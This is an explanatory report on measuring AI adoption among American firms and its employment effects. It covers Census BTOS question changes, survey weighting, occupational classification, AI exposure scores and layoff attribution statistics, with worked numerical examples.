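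In 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau drafted a supplement of AI questions and put it through cognitive testing, in which researchers ask people how they understand a question. After the testing, the Bureau submitted a version for approval in *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub*. Its questions aimed to capture uses of AI, including generative AI, across a broad range of business functions. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau introduced the supplement and changed its regular question to ask whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions".

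The measured rate of AI use rose from about 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent in the first survey round after the wording changed. Under the old wording, it had grown by 3.9 points over the previous year. At that pace, two months of real growth would add about 0.7 points, so the new wording probably accounts for more than six points of the roughly seven-point increase.

The Bureau appears never to have asked both versions in the same round. It collected the last answers to the old question before the government shutdown in the fall and the first answers to the new one afterwards. If it had sent each version to a random half of one panel, the difference between their answers would have measured the effect of the wording directly.

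Allen found that the jump differed greatly between industries, so multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not repair the series. The rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47 percent, in professional services, and by 7.5 points, or 159 percent, in manufacturing. These figures imply that professional firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. A law firm that drafted contracts with AI could already answer yes to the old question because it was using AI to produce a service, while a manufacturer that used AI only in its marketing department could not.

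Answers to the supplement suggest that firms interpreted the old phrase, "producing goods or services", in different ways. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed about 117,000 responses and found that production was among the functions least likely to use AI. Yet if 10 percent of firms used AI in producing goods or services and about 17 percent used it at all, more than half of AI-using firms should have used it in production. Many firms had probably counted as production any work that contributed to what they sold.

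### The missing half of American adoption

For two years the American figures on AI use seemed contradictory. Around 35 to 40 percent of workers used AI on the job, but only 5 to 7 percent of firms reported using it. American workers also used AI more than European workers did, while firm surveys suggested that European firms used it more than American firms. Several early papers concluded that AI was spreading slowly among American firms.

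The economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey, with two European colleagues, investigated in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey in 32 countries that lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. Firms that do can then name the purposes:

| Purpose | Share of AI-using firms in the EU |
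|---|---|
| Marketing and sales | 35% |
| Organizing business processes | 31% |
| Accounting and controlling | 23% |
| Production processes | 21% |

On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose was five times the share using it in production. In early 2025, about 7 percent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. The economists used the European relationship to predict that 34 percent of American firms used AI for any purpose, which would put the United States roughly level with the Netherlands, one of Europe's leaders.

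But when the Census Bureau broadened its question, the result was 17 percent, half the prediction. A prediction based on the October 2025 figure would have been even further off, at 45 percent.

The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but the economists found that leaving them out of the American data made little difference. The European survey's list of technologies is a better explanation. A manager who sees "speech recognition" on the list may remember the software that transcribes her meetings, which she might not think of when asked about AI in general. The BTOS supplements, which asked in more detail, also found higher rates. Nobody has measured how much of the 17-point gap the list explains.

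The prediction may also have been too high. European firms choose from a list that includes production, marketing and accounting. American firms had no such list, so many may have counted other work as producing goods or services. If they did, the 7 percent was not comparable with the European figure for production, and multiplying it by the European ratio would exaggerate total use. The comparison is good evidence that the old question missed much of firms' AI use, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the true rate.

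### Counting firms and counting employees

The BTOS headline rate gives a bakery with three employees the same weight as a supermarket chain with 100,000. According to official figures that Allen cites, about 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only about 27 percent of workers.

Suppose that 17 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI, and 37.5 percent of larger firms do. To find the share of firms, a statistician weights the two rates by the number of firms in each group. To find the share of employees who work at firms using AI, she weights them by employment:

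weighted by firms: (0.95 × 17%) + (0.05 × 37.5%) = 18%

weighted by employment: (0.27 × 17%) + (0.73 × 37.5%) = 32%

The two adoption rates are hypothetical, but the results match the real figures. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

The figure weighted by firms is useful for questions about businesses, such as whether small ones are falling behind. The figure weighted by employment is better for questions about jobs, because it shows how many people work at firms where AI could affect them. But it doesn't show how many of those people use AI. If six people in the supermarket chain's marketing department write advertisements with AI, all 100,000 employees count as working for an AI-using firm.

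The supplement also asked whether workers used AI in their tasks. They did in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function. Some managers evidently knew that their staff used AI but did not count this as the business using it. In other firms, the business used AI but workers did not use it in their tasks, perhaps because the AI ran inside other software.

Even firms that have adopted AI may use it very little. Of the firms that used it in a business function, 57 percent used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions listed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

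### From 9 to 78 percent

Anyone looking for the rate of AI adoption at American workplaces in 2025 could have found very different answers:

| Survey | Date | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, original question | Mid-2025 | Firms using AI in producing goods or services | About 9% |
| BTOS, revised question | December 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
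| BTOS, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | Employees at those firms | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Employees at firms using large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Employees at firms using any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |

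The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty asked executives about AI, and 1,032 answered. Its two figures differ by 24 points because one covers only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while the other covers seven kinds of AI, including large language models, robotics and autonomous vehicles.

Allen suspected that the results varied mainly because the surveys counted different things and sampled different groups. Larger firms use AI more, and only 38 percent of the responses to the Atlanta Fed's survey came from firms with fewer than 50 employees, compared with 90 percent in the BTOS.

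The later Census figures suggest that weighting explains less than this. Weighting raises the BTOS rate from 18 to 32 percent, which narrows the gap with the Atlanta Fed's weighted figure of 78 percent from 60 points to 46. The remaining gap is 22 points if the Atlanta Fed's figure covers only language models.

Some of the remainder probably comes from differences in the questions. The BTOS asks about the last two weeks and gives a few examples, while the Atlanta Fed offers a list. The Atlanta Fed also surveys executives, who may know more about their firm's technology than the people who fill in the BTOS, a nine-minute Census form. In late 2025, 10 to 11 percent of BTOS respondents said they didn't know whether the business used AI. But executives may also feel pressure to look up to date. Firms that refuse to take part could bias either survey.

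Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 more than half of the businesses in data from Ramp were paying for AI. These records cover only Ramp's customers, miss free chatbots, and can't show whether anyone uses the subscriptions a company has paid for.

### The name changes too

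On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the order that led to the switch from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The Census Bureau's new question includes a note that Super Intelligence was formerly called AI. The Bureau also replaced examples such as machine learning and voice recognition with ones such as data analysis, writing computer code and customer service.

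An unfamiliar name might make firms less likely to answer yes, while more practical examples might remind them of things they already do. The Bureau changed the name and the examples at the same time, so its results don't show how much effect each change had.

The share of firms answering yes was 24.6 percent in the last round before the wording changed, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two. The rotating panels allow a better comparison, since the Bureau had questioned the same panels 12 weeks earlier with the old wording. Their rates rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points. In the four rounds before the change, the 12-week increases ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 points. The new wording therefore seems to have had little net effect, although an effect of half a point would be hard to detect.

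IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of firms gave that answer, up from 10 to 11 percent in late 2025. It notes that nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

The 25.0 percent figure for October 19 to November 1, 2026, includes these firms as non-users of AI. If all of them used AI, the figure would be about 39 percent. If they used it at the same rate as the firms that gave a definite answer, the figure would be about 29 percent.

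## Counting occupations and describing tasks

Surveys that ask firms about AI record little about the jobs their employees do. To learn whether the number of invoice clerks has fallen, or whether clerks now do different work, researchers need a count of the people in each occupation and a description of its tasks. American agencies collect the two separately, and they have usually updated the descriptions much more slowly than the counts.

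### How a job gets its code

Interviewers for the Current Population Survey (CPS) ask people what kind of work they do and what their main duties are. Census Bureau coders match each answer to one of more than 500 occupation codes, which follow the Standard Occupational Classification shared by federal agencies. Until 1994, they coded each month's answer separately, so a clerk who said "accounts" in May and "billing" in June could appear to have changed occupation. Interviewers now read back the previous answer and ask whether the job has changed.

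In the 1990s manufacturers contracted out some production work to staffing companies, which belong to a different industry. The Congressional Research Service notes that this affected whether the number of production jobs in manufacturing appeared to rise or fall. Counting jobs by occupation avoids this problem, because an assembler who moves to a staffing company's payroll is still coded as an assembler.

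But the list of occupations goes out of date. Until the 2018 edition gave data scientists their own code, statisticians counted them in a leftover category for mathematical occupations. When a new code comes into use, its count jumps from zero and the old category shrinks, even if nobody has changed jobs. The next edition is due in 2028, so an occupation that AI created in 2023 will have no official count for at least five years.

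Statisticians can bridge such a series break by coding one set of answers under both the old and new lists. Suppose an old category contained 200,000 people, and double coding shows that 30 percent of them, or 60,000, belong under a new code. If the first count under the new code is 66,000, the occupation has grown by 10 percent. But the 30 percent comes from a single date, so applying it to data from ten years earlier assumes that the occupation made up the same share of the old category then.

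### The Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The Department of Labor first published the Dictionary of Occupational Titles in 1939 to help its employment offices match job seekers to vacancies. Analysts visited workplaces, watched people work and wrote a description of each job. They also rated each job on factors such as the mathematics and training time it required and the complexity of the work with data, people and things. The fourth edition, published in 1977, covered about 12,000 occupations.

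*Work, Jobs, and Occupations* (1980), a National Research Council committee's review of that edition, found that the analysts had visited too many factories and too few service workplaces, and had carried over many descriptions from the previous edition with little checking. Some rating scales were poorly defined. The review also found evidence that earlier ratings had undervalued jobs held mostly by women. The Dictionary was therefore weakest on office and service jobs, where most of the computers were going.

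The Department of Labor replaced the Dictionary with O*NET in 1998. O*NET has only about 900 detailed occupations, so each entry covers a wider range of jobs. Most of its ratings come from questionnaires that workers fill in. The department updates a portion of the occupations at a time, so one year's database mixes recent descriptions with much older ones.

### Measuring routine work

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found a new use for the Dictionary in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They reasoned that computers could do tasks that follow explicit rules, such as calculating a bill, and could help people with tasks that don't, such as managing staff or solving new problems. They measured routine work with two of the Dictionary's ratings, one for jobs that require meeting precise standards and one for finger dexterity. They used three other ratings to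 measure nonroutine work.

They attached these ratings to workers in census and CPS data from 1960 to 1998, and used the CPS computer supplements to measure how fast computer use had grown in each industry. Industries where it grew fastest shifted furthest from routine tasks toward nonroutine analysis and management. The pattern was weak in the 1960s, before most industries had many computers, which makes it less likely that these industries were already changing for other reasons. The ratings were crude, though, because they treated finger dexterity as a sign of routine work, and dentists need it even though little of their work is routine.

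Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that changes in tasks could explain about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Nearly half of that effect came from changes within occupations. They could estimate this part only because the Department of Labor had revised some of its occupation descriptions in 1991, which gave them two descriptions of the same jobs to compare.

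A small office shows what a single description of each occupation would miss. It starts with 100 secretaries, whose work is rated 8 out of 10 for routineness, and 100 managers, whose work is rated 2. Later it has 80 secretaries and 120 managers. The secretaries have also shifted their typing to word processors and taken on scheduling and budgets, so their true rating has fallen to 6.

| | Average routine rating |
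|---|---|
| At the start | 5.0 |
| Later, using the old ratings | 4.4 |
| Later, using new ratings | 3.6 |

With the old ratings, a researcher would record a fall of 0.6 when the true fall was 1.4.

### Clerks and bank tellers

In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin used a model of purchases between industries to forecast how many workers the economy would need in 2000. In their scenario with the fastest automation, clerical workers fell from 17.8 percent of the workforce in 1978 to 11.4 percent in 2000.

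In 2000 the CPS counted 18.7 million people in administrative support, or 13.8 percent of workers. This group excluded cashiers, because a change in the occupation codes in the early 1980s had moved them from the clerical group to sales. Adding back the 2.9 million cashiers raises the share to about 16 percent, which means that less than a third of the predicted fall had happened. Leaving them out makes the forecast look fairly good, since about 60 percent of the fall then appears to have happened. The number of administrative support workers had grown by more than two million since 1983, because the whole workforce was growing.

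The decline continued after 2000. Office and administrative support now employs about 11 percent of workers, according to the latest revision of Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025). The comparison is rough because the occupation codes have changed again. Still, Leontief and Duchin seem to have been right that the share would fall, but to have expected the fall about two decades too soon.

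Bank tellers are a well-known counterexample to fears of automation. The economist James Bessen pointed out that the number of American tellers grew modestly while banks installed some 400,000 cash machines. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, but cheaper branches encouraged banks to open about 43 percent more of them. For every 100 original branches, these figures imply a fall from 2,000 tellers to about 1,860, compared with 1,300 if banks had opened no new branches.

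The number of tellers fell after Bessen's figures end, from about 600,000 in the mid-2000s to about 350,000 by 2023, as customers turned to online banking and banks closed branches. A count in 2005 would have suggested that technology posed little threat to tellers' jobs. The counts also don't measure what tellers do. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and accounts, but their occupation code stayed the same.

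### How to build an exposure score

Researchers studying AI use O*NET much as Autor, Levy and Murnane used the Dictionary. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, describe a widely used score developed by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters or an AI model give each task in an occupation one point if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, half a point if that would require extra software or image tools, and otherwise zero. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks.

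Here is how this might work for the invoice clerk. The tasks and ratings are invented.

| Task | Points | Share of her time |
|---|---|---|
| Match bills to orders | 0.5 | 20% |
| Enter amounts in the accounts | 0.5 | 10% |
| Write emails to suppliers | 1 | 5% |
| Summarize overdue bills | 1 | 5% |
| Phone suppliers about errors | 0 | 50% |
| Sort and file paper bills | 0 | 10% |

exposure score = 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50

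weighted by time = (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.10 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 1) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.25

The score halves because she spends most of her day on the phone. It also depends on counting tasks that need extra software as half a point. Once the wholesaler has that software, those tasks should arguably count as a full point, which would raise the unweighted score to 0.67. None of these scores measures whether the wholesaler would still need her.

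Other scores use different evidence. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans surveyed roughly 2,000 online workers on how closely various AI applications were related to human abilities, then combined the answers with O*NET's ratings of the abilities each job requires. Michael Webb compared the wording of AI patents with that of job task descriptions.

Most scores describe AI at one date, but Dominski and Lee had three AI models rate every occupation at four stages of the technology, from machine learning before ChatGPT to AI agents. The average score rises from 12 out of 100 at the first stage to 45 at the last. The three models' scores differ in level but rank occupations in nearly the same order.

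### Exposure and actual use

Until recently, researchers could not check these scores against what people did with AI at work. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher do so in the August 2026 version of their St. Louis Fed paper, using the Real-Time Population Survey. Respondents give their occupation, see its ten most important tasks from O*NET, and report which they do regularly and which they have used generative AI for.

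Exposure explained 5 to 53 percent of the variation in AI use across occupations and 7 to 44 percent across tasks, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their exposure suggested, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they worked tended to use it more. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports similarly wide differences between equally exposed occupations in Europe.

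Some of the unexplained variation is probably noise. Dominski and Lee compared their own scores with the same survey, using occupations with as few as 20 respondents. If 45 percent of an occupation's workers use AI, the rate in a random sample of 20 would differ from the true rate by more than 18 percentage points about one time in ten. No score could predict such errors, so the better scores may be somewhat more accurate than the percentages suggest.

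Chat logs offer another way to measure use. *Working with AI* (2025) sorted 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by the work activities they involved. But a log usually doesn't record the user's occupation, and O*NET describes tasks in terms of particular jobs. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract is drafting a legal document, but the sorting software may classify the conversation as editing text. Bick and his coauthors found that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4 percent of workers.

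### The official exposure categories

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) introduced its own measure of occupations' exposure to AI alongside its ten-year job projections. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) describes the measure as comparing occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure. According to the trade publication TechInformed, BLS combined five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do, and two use records of conversations with Claude and Copilot. BLS then sorted occupations into four groups, with 206 in the top group.

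Combining several sources makes the categories less dependent on any one researcher's choices. But the two sources based on conversations have the sorting problem that Bick and his coauthors describe. The categories are also relative, so they would stay the same if AI became twice as useful in every occupation. They can help in choosing which occupations to watch, and the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* describes a plan to combine such measures with state employment data.

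BLS warns against reading the categories as forecasts. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top group, yet BLS projects that employment will fall by 5 percent by 2035 for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers. It expects the number of office and administrative support jobs to fall by 4 percent.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency assumes technology will progress much as it has in the past, and adjusts its projections only where there is convincing evidence. The projections are therefore more likely to underestimate change if AI spreads faster than earlier technologies. Leontief and Duchin's fast scenario erred in the other direction by assuming that offices would change quickly.

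### Has the mix of jobs changed?

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, took an approach that doesn't require knowing which jobs AI affects. Its researchers measured how much the distribution of workers across occupations had changed since ChatGPT's launch. They used a dissimilarity index, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The standard formula is

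index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share now − share at the start|

Suppose clerks fall from 20 to 18 percent of workers, programmers rise from 10 to 11 percent, and everyone else rises from 70 to 71 percent. The index is ½ × (2 + 1 + 1) = 2 percent, the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix.

The researchers summarized their results for the first 33 months in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. The occupational mix had changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of personal computers and the internet, but the acceleration began before ChatGPT came out. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs was steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from such jobs was not rising. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, from June 2026, reports much the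 same conclusion from a later update.

A quarter of employed adults already used a computer at work in October 1984, but hardly anyone used generative AI in November 2022, so the starting points are not quite comparable. A similar pace of change in the occupational mix could therefore mean that AI is having an effect unusually early, or that something else is causing the change.

The researchers acknowledged that their method could miss small disruptions. If half a million clerks lost their jobs, the index would rise by only about 0.3 percentage point. It would not rise at all if employers replaced young clerks with older ones, or if clerks kept their jobs but did different work. Random variation in the survey pushes the index up, especially when researchers divide workers into many small occupations.

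### Same survey, different answers

Eckhardt and Goldschlag combined CPS data with the exposure score by Felten and his colleagues, which they used to divide occupations into five groups. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage point in the most exposed group and by 0.94 point in the least exposed. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labor force or move to less exposed occupations. Four other scores gave broadly similar results, though under two of them, both produced with AI models, unemployment rose by 0.2 or 0.3 point more among the most exposed workers than among others.

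In July 2025, Dominski and Lee found that occupations whose exposure had risen more had lost employment, and that their workers had higher unemployment and shorter hours. Most of those results disappeared in the November 2026 revision, which uses a new score and a different period. It finds no significant effect on total employment or unemployment, and a slight rise in average hours. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of the increase in exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average office support job and the average computer job.

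The studies now differ in these ways:

| | Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Dominski and Lee, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 to early 2025 | Early 2023 to early 2026 |
| Exposure | Level at one date | Increase since before ChatGPT |
| Adjusts for age, schooling and similar differences | No | Yes |
| Measure of harm to young workers | Unemployment rate | Unemployment rate and number employed |

The choice of exposure score makes only a small difference. When Dominski and Lee used the Eloundou score or a newer one by Felten and his colleagues instead, the decline among young workers was slightly larger.

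How harm is measured matters more. Both studies find that young workers in exposed occupations did not become unemployed at a higher rate than other young workers. But the CPS assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked is not counted in any occupation. If a company stops hiring junior clerks, the number of young clerks falls, but unemployment among clerks may not rise. Dominski and Lee followed people from one month to the next and found signs that fewer young people who had not been working were entering exposed occupations, though these estimates were imprecise. Studies of payroll records have also found fewer young workers in exposed jobs.

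Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided the problem of missing occupations by comparing recent graduates with older graduates and with young workers who had no college degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to either group in summer 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Dominski and Lee, because they found the clearest decline among young workers without a degree.

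The estimates also depend on the period studied. For three-year windows that ended in 2025, Dominski and Lee's estimates were only 3 to 5 percent. The 8 percent figure depends on the first half of 2026, which Eckhardt and Goldschlag could not have included. A large decline among the young also does not contradict a flat total. Workers under 30 are about a quarter of the workforce, so an 8 percent decline among them would reduce total employment by about 2 percent. Dominski and Lee's estimate for total employment was a decline of 1.9 percent, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

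It is less certain that AI caused the decline. People can often do highly exposed jobs from home, and remote work may discourage employers from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. When Dominski and Lee adjusted for how common remote work was in each occupation, the estimate shrank by a third to a half and in some versions was no longer statistically significant. About two-fifths of the original estimate came from occupations with little exposure, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. An aging population that needs more nurses would produce that part of the result even without AI.

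Office and administrative jobs, especially customer service, accounted for 42 percent of the decline, while computer occupations accounted for 2 percent. Bick et al. found that clerical workers use AI less than their exposure would suggest. The two findings are compatible if employers are installing systems that answer customers directly, because the representatives those systems replace need not use AI themselves.

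AI could also harm workers whose own jobs have low exposure. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give the example of a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI starts doing a third of the skilled worker's tasks, so the firm gives her the work of one of the less skilled workers and lays that worker off. The job loss is in the less exposed occupation, so comparing occupations by exposure would make AI look harmless, or even protective.

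## Asking employers and workers why jobs were lost

Comparing occupations can show that jobs are disappearing where AI is most capable, but it can't show that AI is the cause. An attribution question directly asks an employer why it cut jobs, or a worker why she lost hers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has collected answers to such questions since 1984, and employers have rarely named technology.

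### Ten layoffs out of 6,500

For years the federal government knew little about why workplaces closed or how many did. Bolle (1993) noted in *Plant Closings, Mass Layoffs, and Worker Dislocations* that the government still published no counts of plant closings after two legislative attempts to require them.

BLS later ran the Mass Layoff Statistics program, with annual figures from 1996. A layoff counted if at least 50 people filed new claims for unemployment insurance against one employer within five weeks, and at least 50 workers were out of work for more than 30 days. Employers gave a reason, and BLS put each layoff in a single category. The table shows some of the categories for 2012, from BLS's *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013).

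| Reason | Workers who lost jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal work or vacation period | 402,445 | 32.0% |
| Contract completed | 357,518 | 28.4% |
| Slack work | 73,880 | 5.9% |
| Reorganization or restructuring | 44,088 | 3.5% |
| Cost cutting | 32,017 | 2.5% |
| Automation or technological advances | 1,613 | 0.1% |
| Employer did not know | 131,175 | 10.4% |
| Employer refused to answer | 67,080 | 5.3% |

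Employers blamed automation for only ten of the year's 6,500 mass layoffs. The numbers for 2010 and 2011 were similarly small. Leaving out seasonal layoffs, completed contracts and employers who gave no reason raises automation's share of the job losses only to about 0.5 percent.

Technology probably caused some of the job losses recorded under other categories. An insurer that installs a claims system, merges two departments and lays off 60 people could truthfully choose automation, reorganization or cost cutting. If technology was the real cause of a tenth of the job losses attributed to reorganization and cost cutting, the automation count would be almost six times as large, but still only 0.7 percent of the total.

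The 50-claim threshold also excluded gradual cuts, such as when an office let ten clerks go every few months. Office and administrative jobs shrank as a share of employment in these years, but hardly any of that decline appeared in the statistics as automation.

An earlier survey suggests that results depend heavily on whether respondents can give several answers. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, contacted businesses that appeared to have closed or made large permanent layoffs in 1983 or 1984. Its report *Dislocated Workers* (1986) shows that 16 percent of them considered automation of production a significant factor, compared with 70 percent for reduced demand, 69 percent for increased competition and 57 percent for high labor costs. The average business named more than four factors.

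The question alone cannot explain the difference between 16 percent and ten layoffs in 6,500. The earlier survey left out temporary layoffs, and most of its larger workplaces were factories. But the BLS figures would have listed a business that names four causes under only one of them, and automation was seldom the most obvious cause.

BLS reported that employers attributed a quarter of the job losses in 2002 to internal restructuring, another label that could cover new technology. In 2007 it reorganized its list of reasons and added four, including cost cutting. According to *Improvements to Mass Layoff Economic Reasons* (2007), later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. In 2013, nine years before ChatGPT came out, BLS had to cut its budget by more than $30 million and ended the program.

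### Three ways to lose a job

BLS also asks workers why they lost their jobs. In the early 1980s, officials feared that many people laid off from steel and car plants would never find similar work, but estimates of how many were speculative and varied widely. The Department of Labor therefore paid for a supplement to the Current Population Survey (CPS) in January 1984.

*Displaced workers of 1979-83* (Flaim and Sehgal, 1985) starts with about 13.9 million adults who reported losing a job in the previous five years because of a closing or a layoff without recall. Flaim and Sehgal dropped 2.4 million whose reasons were seasonal or hard to classify. The rest had lost their jobs because the plant or company had closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer had abolished their position or shift. Excluding anyone who had held the job for less than three years left 5.1 million displaced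 workers. A two-year cutoff would have given 6.9 million, and a five-year cutoff 3.2 million.

None of the three reasons mentions technology. A typist whose employer bought word processors would probably have said that her position was abolished, but so would a manager who lost his job in a merger. A worker whose employer went out of business because a rival factory had new machines would have said that the plant closed.

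The Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses these reasons in the supplement, which it repeats every two years. In January 2026 it counted 3.3 million people who had lost long-held jobs in the previous three years, and 4.1 million who had lost jobs held for less time. Distribution Strategy's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors* reports that 44 percent of those who lost long-held jobs did so because their employer eliminated their position or shift. In 1984 the figure was about 10 percent.

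AI could be part of that increase, because most jobs lost directly to software would be recorded as eliminated positions. But the 1984 survey followed two recessions that closed many factories and left others short of orders, so the other two reasons were unusually common then. Adding "new technology" to the list of reasons would help only if workers knew whether it had caused their job loss.

### What honest answers leave out

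Questions about layoffs miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. If an insurer installs an AI system and doesn't replace the claims handlers who leave that year, the insurer has no layoffs to explain and there are no displaced workers to interview.

Employers' answers also miss part of AI's effect when jobs disappear at a company other than the one using it. Suppose an insurer uses AI to cut its prices, wins customers from a competitor and hires five people, while the competitor lays off 20. The competitor attributes the layoffs to insufficient work, and the first insurer reports that AI increased its employment. Both answers are accurate, but a survey would record a gain of five jobs from AI when the two companies together had lost 15.

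A manager may also be unable to answer for her own company, because the effect depends on something she can't observe:

effect of AI = employment now − what employment would have been without AI

If a company grew from 100 to 104 employees in a year but would have grown to 110 without AI, then AI reduced employment there by six jobs. A manager who sees four more employees than last year may well answer that AI increased employment or made no difference.

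Employers can also overstate how many jobs were lost to AI. If a company buys AI software and cuts 20 jobs in the same month, its manager may sincerely attribute all 20 cuts to the software, even if weak sales would have forced them anyway.

### What firms report about AI and employment

The Census Bureau has twice put an attribution question in its two-weekly business survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS): "how did the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) affect this business's total employment?" The question covers the last six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the answers:

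| Effect on employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Did not change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These are almost certainly percentages of firms that use AI, though published summaries sometimes don't specify which firms they mean. Only about 5 percent of firms used AI at the time of the earlier supplement, so if the 5.4 percent reporting a change had been a share of all firms, every user would have had to report one. The Census researchers' abstract, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Impact of AI on the economy*, also gives the share reporting a change beside a figure that is explicitly for firms using AI. Tabarrok also concludes that most "firms using AI" report no effect.

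The base matters because the number of users has grown. As a share of all firms, those reporting that AI reduced their employment were roughly

2023–24: 2.6% × 5% = 0.13%

2025–26: 2.0% × 18% = 0.36%

The share of AI users reporting a decrease fell, while the share of all firms reporting one nearly tripled. Part of that increase comes from the broader definition of AI use that the Bureau adopted in November 2025. About 10 percent of firms used AI under the old definition, which would put the later share of all firms reporting a decrease closer to 0.2 percent. The new definition may also have lowered the share among AI users, because it includes firms that use AI only for small tasks such as drafting advertisements.

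The same problem affects the answers about tasks. Among firms where AI had taken over some of their employees' tasks, the share reporting "a large number" rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent, and the share reporting "a moderate number" rose from 13 to 22 percent. Tabarrok takes this as a sign that substitution is growing. But the share of AI-using firms where AI had taken over any tasks fell from about 27 to 10 percent. Multiplying the figures suggests that the share of all AI-using firms reporting a large or moderate number fell from about 4 to 3 percent. Perhaps AI replaced more work within the firms that used it most, while most of the new users did little with it.

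The answers also don't show how many jobs were gained or lost. A firm that hired one AI specialist offsets a firm that cut 500 people. Tabarrok reports that weighting by employment gives essentially the same percentages, so large firms don't answer very differently from small ones. But this weighting uses the total number of employees at each firm, not the number it hired or cut.

The answers are more useful for showing which firms cut jobs. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in many business functions and had invested in changing their operations. Once the researchers allowed for both, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts. These are correlations, but they fit the history of electric power, which had its large effects after factories reorganized. Few firms have reorganized that much for AI, since 64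 percent of the firms using it had changed nothing about the business to do so.

### Executives' forecasts and workers' memories

Yotzov and his coauthors asked their panel of executives about a longer period. According to Goldschlag's summary, 89 to 91 percent of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, but only 39 to 42 percent expected no effect over the next three.

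The roughly 60 percent of firms that expected an effect did not all expect to cut jobs, because the figures cover productivity as well as employment, and some firms expect to hire. Executives may also predict more change than occurs. In the first BTOS supplement, about 12 percent of AI users expected AI to change their employment in the near future. Two years later, 4.3 percent reported such a change in the previous six months. Similarly, almost 35 percent expected AI to perform tasks that workers used to do, and 10 percent later reported this. The later answers come from a larger and less committed group of users, so the comparison is imperfect, but firms have been much better at predicting whether they would use AI than how it would affect their workforce.

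Workers report more job losses from AI than employers' answers suggest. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,250 employed adults in the summer of 2026 and reported the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3 percent said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or advancement.

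Three percent of the country's roughly 163 million employed people would be about five million. The January 2026 supplement counted 7.4 million people displaced for any reason over three years. If both figures were right, AI would have caused most of that displacement, which is hard to reconcile with what employers report.

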